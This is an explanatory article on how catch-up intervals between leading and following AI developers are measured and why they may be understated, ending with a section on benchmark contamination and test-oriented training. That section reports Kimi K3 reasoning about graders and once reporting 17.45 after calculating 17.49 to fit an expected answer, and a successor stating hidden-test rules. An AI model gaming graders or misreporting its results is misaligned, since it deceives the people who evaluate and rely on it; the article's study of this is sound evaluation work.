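# Why AI catch-up intervals may look shorter than they really are

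## What is a catch-up interval, and how is it measured?

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and other companies release models of about the same ability some months later. The catch-up interval is the time between the day one developer's model (the leader's) first reaches some level of ability and the day another developer's model (a follower's) does. It matters because it is roughly how long a leading company, or its country, has an ability that its rivals lack. A company whose model can find software flaws that no other model can find has much more time to use it if rivals take a year to catch up than if they take a few weeks. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an article about the head of the chip maker Nvidia, puts the US lead over China at about seven months. It treats even that as critical, since the government and companies can use the time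 to strengthen their defences before such abilities spread.

According to several analyses, the delay is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, described the two months before their August article as a breakout period for freely downloadable models. But the measured delays may be too short. Followers may prepare for the best-known tests or train on the leader's outputs. They may also match some of the leader's skills but not the rest, and averages often leave out performance levels that no follower has matched yet. The rule for when to start and stop the clock can by itself change the measured delay several-fold, so the delay has to be counted carefully.

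### Who is following whom

Analysts usually measure the catch-up interval between release dates. A score gap is the difference in measured ability between the best leading model and the best following model on a single day. On a graph of ability over time, the interval is the horizontal distance between the two curves, and the score gap is the vertical distance. The upper curve is the frontier, meaning the most capable publicly known models at a given date.

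A model can exist before the public knows about it. scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but that its employees had access to a model of that name from February 24. Intervals measured between release dates leave out those six weeks. Followers also hold models before releasing them, which cancels some of the error, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

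Almost all the evidence comes from two comparisons. One compares open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, with closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. The other compares Chinese models with US models. The two comparisons overlap because many of the strongest open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). But Alibaba, also a Chinese company, keeps its Qwen3-Max closed, and the US company OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. In July 2024 the best open-weight model was also American, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and no Chinese model was close to it.

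The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the most capable models by an average of three months, over a period that began in January 2023. For Chinese models against US ones since 2023, it found an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It is therefore wrong to quote the three-month figure as China's lag, though some of the difference between the two averages may come from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up.

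Another closed US developer often catches up with the leader before any open-weight or Chinese developer does, so neither number measures how long one company leads alone. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped its index of model ability for roughly a year from March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

A catch-up interval also depends on the test, or benchmark, used to measure it. Developers can see the tasks in a public benchmark and prepare for them, while all or most of the tasks in a held-out benchmark are private. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a held-out benchmark called PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. Followers tend to look further behind on held-out benchmarks. The interval also depends on the subject tested. Epoch AI's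 *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

### Starting and stopping a clock

The simplest method uses one benchmark at a time. An analyst picks a series of scores, say every five percentage points, and for each one finds the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass it. The catch-up interval is the time from the closed model's release to the open-weight model's.

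OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. If o1-preview was the first model to pass a given benchmark score and R1 was the first open-weight model to pass it, the catch-up interval for that score is 130 days, or 4.3 months. Repeating this calculation for many scores and benchmarks produces a range of intervals, which are then averaged.

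The subtraction is easy, but the underlying records are often poor. Few benchmarks have results for every model, and if nobody tested the model that would have crossed 60% first, the measured interval starts or ends too late. A strong new release can cross six thresholds at once, and counting the same pair of models once for each threshold gives that pair six times the weight. The first model to cross a threshold has often scored well partly by luck. Where testers have tried more closed models than open-weight ones, closed models have more chances to cross early by luck, which makes the measured interval somewhat too long, the opposite of the suspected bias.

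A variant of the method uses the follower's own score as the threshold. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) takes a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted combination of benchmarks, and looks for the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. By this rule, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Applying the same rule to the index scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 roughly doubles the interval, to 6.9 months, because on that index Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed GLM-5.2's level in November 2025.

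### Putting many tests on one scale

Once the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and the analyst has to move to a harder one on which older models may have no results. Item response theory (IRT) is a way around this problem. Psychometricians developed it for exams, to estimate both the students' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. Applied to AI, it estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from a large table of successes and failures.

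CAISI uses the version with one parameter per task:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ). Raising θ by a given amount therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, hard or easy. Adding the same constant to every θ and every δ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

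CAISI reports the abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. A 200-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three, and a 400-point lead multiplies them by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, which is a success rate of 10/11, or about 91%. In CAISI's results from spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14. On this scale, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, and about 61% of those that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves one time in ten.

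CAISI converted points to months by fitting one straight line through the successive best US models and another through the best Chinese ones. The underlying estimates use 16 benchmarks and 35 models, with five subject areas weighted equally. The US line is roughly eight months ahead. This figure compares US and Chinese models rather than closed and open ones, although DeepSeek V4 Pro is also open-weight.

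### Epoch's daily comparison

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, the ability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope a, which sets how steeply scores rise around that point. A model of ability C then has an expected score of σ(a(C − D)). Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores only models with at least four benchmark results. The scale is linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of tasks a model could complete, measured in human working time.

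In May 2026 Epoch AI used the index to compare open-weight with closed models on each day from January 1 to May 28. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model at the time was not significantly better. The catch-up interval is the number of days since that date. It averaged four months, and the average score gap over the same period was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

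The measured interval depends a good deal on what counts as "not significantly better". Epoch drew random samples, with repeats, from its benchmark scores and refitted the index to each sample. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher than the older record holder in at least 5% of the refits. This is a generous test. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be the higher of the two, the average interval rose from four months to six.

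Under the 5% rule, the less data there is on a follower, the sooner it counts as having caught up, because its possible scores cover a wider range. In the China versus US comparison, for example, Epoch's September 2026 data give Qwen3-Max an estimated score of 143.8, with a 90% interval that reaches up to 157.8. The rule would count it as a match for GPT-5, which scored 150 and came out only seven weeks before it. Going by the central estimates, the US frontier had passed Qwen3-Max's level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly six months before Qwen3-Max came out.

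Relying on central estimates is also risky, because tiny differences in score can change the interval by months. In the May data, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just below GPT-5, which put it eight months behind the US frontier when it was released in April 2026. Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, and by September GLM-5.1's score had risen to 150.85. That put it above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and its interval at release fell to 4.6 months.

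Unlike the threshold method, Epoch's daily average also includes the days spent waiting for a stronger follower. During that wait, the interval grows by one day every day as long as the old match stands, and it drops when a stronger follower appears. A comparison made on the day a follower launches, when people are most likely to make one, measures the interval just after it has dropped.

Epoch warns that its estimate may be too short because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

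### From points to months

Many sources give only a score gap. A simple conversion turns it into time:

interval ≈ score gap ÷ speed of the frontier

Suppose the frontier rises steadily by v points a month and the follower is G points below it today. The leader was then at the follower's current level G/v months ago. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the speed since April 2024 at about 15 ECI points a year, or 1.25 a month. At that speed, a gap of 8 points equals 8 ÷ 1.25 = 6.4 months. Epoch's fit to its September 2026 data gives 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, or about 1.17 a month, which makes the same gap 6.9 months. Both results are close to the six months from Epoch's stricter criterion and well above the four-month headline figure, as one would expect if the headline figure is short in large part because of how near-ties are treated.

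Under this conversion, an interval can also shrink while the gap in points stays the same. Epoch earlier estimated that the frontier rose by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024, so an 8-point gap equalled about a year. At 15 points a year, the same gap equals about half a year. The frontier may since have sped up again. Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, reports a November 2026 finding by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since then, on Anthropic's own version of the index. If the whole frontier moved at 29 points a year and the units were the same, an 8-point gap would equal 3.3 months.

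That is probably too low, since METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when it added other companies' models. An acceleration of 1.4 times would give about 4.6 months. Either way, we can't infer much about followers from a fall in the number of months without checking the number of points.

The measured score gap between two models can also change when the data are revised. Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in the same week of April 2026. The gap between them was 7.8 points in Epoch's May data and 10.7 in its September data. At 14 points a year, that revision adds about two and a half months to the interval.

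### One follower, four intervals

DeepSeek's R1 is a good case for seeing how far the rules can diverge. In Epoch's September 2026 data o1-preview has a score of 135.8, R1 has 139.7 and the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, has 142.7. DeepSeek published a revised R1 in May 2025, with a score of 142.0. Here is what these dates and scores give:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Interval |
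|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2024: o1, the first model to score higher than R1 | January 20, 2025: R1 | 1.1 months |
| November 14, 2024: Epoch's trend line for the frontier reaches R1's score | January 20, 2025: R1 | 2.2 months |
| September 12, 2024: o1-preview | January 20, 2025: R1 | 4.3 months |
| September 12, 2024: o1-preview | May 28, 2025: revised R1 | 8.5 months |

The interval is 8.5 months on any composite score that the January R1 just misses and the revised version passes. On the ECI, the January version beats o1-preview by about four points, so the threshold figure of 4.3 months stands. If anything, that figure is slightly too long, since R1 did more than match o1-preview. The 1.1-month figure is too short, because R1 had not reached o1. The trend-line estimate falls between these two figures, but it compares R1 with a point on a line rather than with an actual model.

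Near-ties again make it hard to say when open-weight models caught up with the full o1. The revised R1 is 0.7 points below o1, well within the margin of error, and counting it as a match gives a catch-up interval of 5.3 months. The first open-weight model with a higher central estimate than o1 is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from July 2025, which gives an interval of 7.2 months.

scaling01 ran into the same choice with Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, in a comparison of Chinese with US models. Its preliminary ECI score lay between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Counting from the stronger of these gives 4.4 months and counting from the weaker gives 5.3. Lines fitted through the best models of each country give 6.1 months, more than either, because a fitted line gives little credit to one unusually strong release. scaling01 prefers the lines, since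 they treat both sides alike and show whether the distance is growing, but concedes that they could put Kimi K3 at a disadvantage if it marks a real break in the trend. On the Artificial Analysis index the same two neighbouring-model counts come to only 1.2 and 1.6 months.

### Looking back and looking forward

All the figures for R1 and Kimi K3 so far are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. A forward-looking interval measures how long a follower takes to reach the leader's current capability. scaling01 estimated one for Mythos Preview. Epoch had not scored that model, but scores converted from Anthropic's own index put it at about 161. The trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a 90% band of 8.7 to 14.4 months. That is nearly twice the backward-looking interval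 of 6.1 months from the same trend lines.

The backward-looking interval is the score gap divided by the leader's past rate of improvement, while the forward-looking interval is the gap divided by the follower's future rate. If the gap is 8 points, the leader improved by 1.25 points a month and the follower will gain 1 point a month, the backward-looking interval is 6.4 months and the forward-looking one is 8 months. The two are equal only if the leader and the follower improve at the same steady rate.

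The forward-looking interval, which is the time the leader still has, is the one that matters for judging how much advantage a lead could confer. Nobody can measure it until it ends, so analysts mostly publish backward-looking figures. They then have to choose whether to date each interval by its start or its end. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 can be plotted at September 2024, when the interval began, or at January 2025, when it ended. On a chart arranged by start date, the most recent intervals can appear only if they were short, because the long ones have not ended yet.

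## Who says the intervals are shrinking, and on what evidence?

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis make the boldest version of the claim. They compare open-weight models with closed ones and conclude that the time open-weight developers take to match the first closed model of a generation has roughly halved with each generation. Their three intervals are about 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months. Another halving would make the next one about ten weeks.

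Other measurements also suggest that the intervals have shrunk, and the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 prompted reports that the gap was closing fast. But most of the decline happened before 2025, and Epoch AI's index shows little or no shrinking since then.

### A new set of tests for each era

Every benchmark eventually stops separating the best models, so Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and use a separate set of benchmarks for each.

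The "early scaling" era runs from 2022 to 2024. Its tests are GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems), TriviaQA (factual questions) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects). The tests for the "reasoning" era of 2024 and 2025 include the AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard specialist questions. The tests for the "agentic" era, which began in 2025, are Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking and DeepSWE, which involve long tasks in software engineering, web research and office work. The researchers ran most of the tests themselves and chose newer ones for the third era to limit memorisation.

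Each model's combined score is the plain average of its test results, each scaled so that the era's best result on that test is 100. In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 75.7 and Meta's Llama-2-70B, the first open-weight model to come near the frontier, scores 39.9. The first open-weight model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo is Llama-3.1-405B, with 86. OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers on March 1, 2023, and Meta released Llama-3.1-405B on July 23, 2024, an interval of 16.8 months.

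In the second era, DeepSeek's R1 starts 12.1 points behind. The revised R1 closes that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview, with a score of 78. The third era begins with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passes it 4.8 months later with a score of 56.3.

The same tests give an even shorter interval for the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had come out 37 days earlier. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the products built around it and partly because they don't think benchmarks measure real work very well.

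They also answer an objection to the short third interval, that US companies may now hold models back longer for safety testing, which would start the clock late and make followers look faster. OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. Even if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released Fable 5 only 114 days later. Going by these two cases, counting from the end of training would lengthen the early intervals more than the recent ones, so the decline would be steeper.

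The scores are harder to compare across eras because a point is not worth the same amount in each. If the best model of an era scores only 20% on a test, each percentage point on that test counts as five points after scaling. This affects the contrast Cloutier and colleagues draw between the 12.1-point gap at the start of the second era and the 35.8-point gap at the start of the first. The intervals in months don't have this problem, so the case for halving has to rest on them.

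### How firm is the halving?

With only three intervals, chance alone would order them from longest to shortest one time in six. Each interval also depends on which models are chosen to mark its start and end, and there are reasonable alternatives in all three eras.

The French company Mistral released the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and said that it matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard benchmarks. If so, the interval in the first era was about nine months. But a developer's claim about its own model is weak evidence, and the SemiAnalysis scores put the match seven months later. Epoch AI's ECI scores, published in May 2026, suggest a date in between. Meta's Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, scores 122.7, well above the 112.9 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's June 2023 version, and even the much smaller Llama 3-8B scores 115.9. By that measure, the interval was at most 13.6 months.

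However, GPT-3.5 Turbo was hardly the frontier, since OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks later. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Epoch AI puts the gap at about 14 months, treating DeepSeek-V2's score of 125 as level with GPT-4's 126. If a match requires a clearly higher score than GPT-4's, the first model to qualify is Llama-3.1-405B, after 16.3 months.

In the second era, the original R1 had already passed o1-preview on the ECI, which cuts the interval from 8.5 months to 4.3.

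In the third era, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and did better on SemiAnalysis's own tests. Cloutier and colleagues still start with Opus 4.5 because most experts date the agentic era from it, given its reliability. They therefore choose the starting model by reputation but use a benchmark score to decide when another model has caught up. Starting with GPT-5.2 instead, they find that GLM-5.2 closed the gap in six months. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 fell about a point short of GPT-5.2, which is well within the margin of error. Kimi K3 did surpass GPT-5.2, seven months after GPT-5.2 came out.

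| Choice of models | First era | Second era | Third era |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 16.8 months | 8.5 months | 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.2 starts the third era | 16.8 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Mixtral ends the first era and the original R1 ends the second | about 9 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Both changes together | about 9 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| ECI central estimates: GPT-4 to Llama-3.1-405B, o1-preview to R1, GPT-5.2 to Kimi K3 | 16.3 | 4.3 | 7.1 |

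In every row, the interval falls by half or more from the first era to the second. From the second to the third, it falls only in the row where the revised R1, rather than the original, counts as the match for o1-preview, and it rises in the other three.

The third interval could be even longer or much shorter, depending on which model it starts from. According to Epoch AI, Opus 4.5 scored 149.6 on the ECI, slightly less than the 150 that GPT-5 had reached in August 2025. Open-weight models took about eight months to pass GPT-5. But one could also date the agentic era from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and made its coding agent Claude Code generally available. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 passed Opus 4's ECI score two months later. Neither eight months nor two is a fair replacement for 4.8 months, because the ECI covers much more than agentic work.

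Choosing the first model of an era as the target also makes open-weight developers look further behind in the first interval than they were. Llama-3.1-405B ended that 17-month interval in July 2024, when the best closed model available was the one-month-old Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch's October 2025 scores put the two models level. By that measure, the open-weight lag was shorter in the summer of 2024 than the average for 2026.

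### The index that was heading for zero

A second piece of evidence, from yaroslavvb, also compares open-weight with closed models, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It gives the lag behind closed models for each of the 23 open-weight models that had set a new open-weight record by mid-June 2026. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, whose score Claude 3 Opus had reached the previous winter. For the strongest releases of spring 2026, the lag ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to about 3.5 months.

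Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on this index and found that the lag would reach zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not believe this projection and repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average lag was just under five months, with an almost flat trend. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other tests had risen moderately.

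The lag on a combined index can fall while the average lag on its parts stays the same. Suppose that on test i the follower is gᵢ points behind and the frontier gains vᵢ points a month, so that the lag on that test is gᵢ/vᵢ. For an index that gives each test a weight wᵢ,

lag on the index = Σwᵢgᵢ ÷ Σwᵢvᵢ

This is an average of the lags on the separate tests, weighted by wᵢvᵢ, so a test counts more the faster the frontier is moving on it. For example, an index might give equal weight to coding and science. In coding, the frontier gains four points a month and the follower is one month behind. In science, the frontier gains one point a month and the follower is nine months behind. The plain average of the two lags is five months, but the lag on the index is (4 × 1 + 1 × 9) ÷ 5 = 2.6 months. If followers concentrate on the skill that is improving fastest, they shorten their lag on that skill,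 and that lag also gets more weight in the average.

The series' peak of almost ten months at the end of 2024 is also doubtful. yaroslavvb points out that the index relies on today's hard benchmarks, so older models score near the bottom of the scale, where their order is noisy. On Epoch's October 2025 scores, the first closed models to pass DeepSeek V3's level were o1-preview and o1-mini, which came out only 3.4 months before it. Without that peak, the intervals shrink much less.

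The predicted date has now passed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), published on December 4, puts Moonshot's latest open-weight model 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. In June the best open-weight model was nine points behind, though the two figures may come from different versions of the index. The article also gives a catch-up interval of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, measured on another index against an unnamed US model. This interval is no shorter than the lags of that spring.

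### A gap of 2.7%

The figure journalists and officials have probably heard most often compares US and Chinese models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that the performance gap between them has "effectively closed", with the best US model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* cites the report as a sign that Chinese models have largely erased the US advantage, alongside former White House AI adviser David Sacks's estimate that the US leads by six to nine months.

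The 2.7% figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464.

As with CAISI's scores, only the differences between these ratings are meaningful. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would not change any predictions about votes, but it would turn the 2.7% lead into 8.4%. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a 39-point lead means the US model would win about 56% of votes against the Chinese one.

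The points can be roughly converted to months. The top US rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, 39 points equal 5.2 months, so the "effectively closed" gap is about as long as many other estimates of China's lag.

It had also grown since February 2025, when R1 trailed the best US model by five points, or less than a month at the same speed. The report's gap between open-weight and closed models followed a similar course, shrinking from 174 points in May 2023 to seven in August 2024, then growing to 49, or about six and a half months, by March 2026. Stanford HAI describes this second gap as having "reopened". Both gaps are larger than at their lowest point but still far smaller than in 2023.

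### Reactions to Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is both Chinese and open-weight, so commentators cited its launch when comparing Chinese models with US ones and open models with proprietary ones. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K3's performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable. Hsiao (2026), in *Moonshot's free Kimi K3 matches Anthropic's Opus 4.8*, called the gap between open and proprietary models the narrowest yet. Analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, thought K3 could narrow the gap with the US within "weeks".

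Kimi K3 caused excitement because of when it launched. scaling01 notes that it came out 49 days after Opus 4.8, 37 days after Fable 5 and seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had matched any of these models, the catch-up interval would have been under two months. scaling01's own ECI estimates of the interval between US and Chinese models ranged from 4.4 to 6.1 months.

Even the shortest intervals need a small correction. Moonshot announced the model on July 16 but promised to publish the weights only by July 27. Until people can download the weights, the model has not caught up as an open-weight model. Counting to July 27 lengthens the interval after Fable 5 from 37 days to 48.

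The scores that Moonshot published itself may be too high. SPAR (2026), a research programme in AI safety, found that developers report benchmark scores five percentage points higher on average than independent testers do. But it found no significant difference in this gap between US and Chinese companies, so the exaggeration should largely cancel out when comparing them. In SPAR's data, the US lead has narrowed a good deal since 2023, although its size varies almost fivefold depending on the metric.

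In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* compared that estimate with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was rivalling the best US models on important benchmarks ten weeks later. Kimi K3's scores were on general benchmarks, so they can't refute an estimate about cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's October estimate of the open-weight lag in cybersecurity was still at the lower end of Amodei's range.

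The UK's AI Security Institute offers better evidence that the intervals have shrunk recently. NDTV reports that the institute found leading Chinese open-weight models to be four to seven months behind closed frontier models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

### The series that stay flat

Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models have, if anything, gone up. The average lag rose from three months in the October 2025 estimate to four in early 2026, and the average score gap rose from seven ECI points to eight. This is weak evidence of growth, since the more precise value of the first estimate is 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The first estimate also averages the lag over levels of ability, while the second averages it over days. Still, if the lag had halved with each new generation, a drop should have been visible in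 these estimates, and there is none.

An older estimate by Epoch AI put open-weight models five to 22 months behind. Epoch made it before the index existed, so part of the apparent sharp drop to the later figures may come from the change in how the gap was measured.

Epoch's estimate that Chinese models have lagged US ones by an average of seven months since 2023 does not show that the lag has stayed the same, though it is sometimes read that way. The longest lag, 14 months, came in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, and later lags were shorter. The most recent evidence counts against continued shrinking. CAISI's estimate of about eight months in spring 2026 is no lower than Epoch's average for the whole period, though CAISI uses different tests. In the open-weight comparison, Interconnects finds that the lag on the ECI has stayed between roughly three and seven months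 since R1 came out in January 2025.

Most of these results are consistent with intervals that shrank a lot between 2023 and early 2025 and then stopped shrinking. The early intervals were long largely because of GPT-4, and a trend that starts with its unusually long lead will slope downwards almost regardless of what happened afterwards. The UK figures are the main exception, and suggest that some shrinking may have continued into 2026.

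### Why some of the shrinking could be real

One good reason to expect followers to catch up faster than they did in 2023 is that ideas spread. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company makes a research advance, trains a model on it and sells it widely. Competitors then work out what the company did and copy it. The idea behind o1 was partly known before the model's release. By mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering, and OpenAI's hiring and published work already pointed towards reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1 appeared. R1's training method made it easier for the next followers to catch up, since it requires neither labelled data nor a separate model to judge the answers.

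The leader also shows that something can be done. Before o1, a company that spent much of its computing budget on training models to reason at length was gambling. Once o1 came out, companies knew that some version of the idea worked, even if they didn't know the method, and could drop other projects to look for it. This spares followers many failed experiments, which matters because they can afford fewer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

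However, leaked ideas and the leader's example explain why intervals are short, not necessarily why they would keep getting shorter. For intervals to keep shrinking, ideas would have to leak faster than before, or the leader's example would have to reveal more. Intervals could also lengthen if companies publish less about their methods.

More frequent releases can explain a decline in catch-up intervals over time. Cloutier and colleagues found that the leading closed developers released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Followers have sped up too. Meta took nine months to get from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Z.ai released five models, from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.2, between September 30, 2025 and June 16, 2026, or one every 65 days on average.

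A catch-up interval can end only on a day when a follower releases something. If a follower becomes able to match the leader at a random moment between two releases, it takes half a release cycle on average for a release to show it. With nine months between releases, the average wait is four and a half months, and with 65 days it is about one month. Moving from the longer cycle to the shorter one therefore takes almost three and a half months off the average interval, even if the follower has become no better at building models. Having several followers shortens the wait further, because the interval ends when any one of them releases a model that matches the leader's.

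This shrinking is real for anyone who cares about when a capability becomes available, but it can't go on for long. Once releases are two months apart, more frequent releases can shorten the wait by only about another month. The wait could also grow again. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that US limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's next model into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

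## How does preparing for public benchmarks shorten the measured interval?

A model's benchmark scores can rise by more than its general ability. If a follower gains more from this than the leader does, it seems to catch up sooner than it has. The extra points come mainly from test questions leaking into the training data, or from a developer training on tasks built to resemble the test, publishing the best result from many versions of a model, or reporting only the benchmarks that suit it. Leaked questions and look-alike tasks change the model itself, so its score is too high whoever runs the test. Independent testing can undo much of the effect of picking versions and benchmarks.

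### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can be accidental, because people copy the questions and answers of public benchmarks all over the web, and developers train their models on text from the web.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues tested four Chinese base models for leaked benchmark questions. Base models have been through the first stage of training but not the later stages that turn them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, though none of them was in the prompt. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from one of the original programming problems. In all, it wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval with their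 reference solutions and 80% of the school-mathematics questions in GSM8K. For DeepSeek's base model, the figures were 9% and under 1%.

Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. Xiaomi's model lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek's 1.5 and Tencent's 1.3. The 16.6-point drop probably overstates how much ERNIE gained from the leaks, since it could have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. The other three models averaged about 79 before the correction, so if ERNIE is about as good as they are, the leaks added roughly six points to its score.

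The effect of a leak depends on how often the questions appear in the training data and on the size of the model. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on small models trained on text containing zero to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The largest had only 344 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than today's best models, so the result may not hold for them. If it does, a leading company with a bigger model would benefit more from the same leak.

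### Training on tasks that resemble the test

Much of the later training of AI models is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers can build these practice tasks, called environments, to look like a popular benchmark. The model then learns real skills along with habits that help only on that test, such as using the expected output format or guessing what the grader will check.

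Training for one style of coding test can lower scores on others. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compares seven models with versions of them that had extra training for one style of test. On three other coding benchmarks, the share of correct answers fell from 52.4% to 43.1%. The versions with extra training often wrapped their programs in formatting that the grading software couldn't read, and more than half of the new failures were conceptual errors.

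Some models also seem to reason a lot about how they will be graded. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio, reports how often models' written reasoning referred to a grader, a reference solution or how the test was built. Kimi K3 made such references in 61% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 28% and the GPT-5.6 models in 10 to 14%. On a separate set of tasks with all mention of evaluation removed, Kimi K3 still made them in 29% of runs. In one case it calculated 17.49 but reported 17.45, which fitted the answer it thought the grader expected.

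Heavy training against graders would explain this, but LatchBio did not observe Kimi K3's training, and it suspects that other models reason the same way but less explicitly. On LatchBio's own tests, runs with these references tended to score lower.

Qin and colleagues have more specific evidence about the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, and it grades the results with hidden tests. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Kimi K3 did so on one. In a music task that called for a harmony in the style of Bach, the newer model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. It might have learned those ranges from music textbooks, but that wouldn't explain why the count rose from one task to nine between two closely related models. Either the hidden tests leaked,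 or the newer model trained on something very like them.
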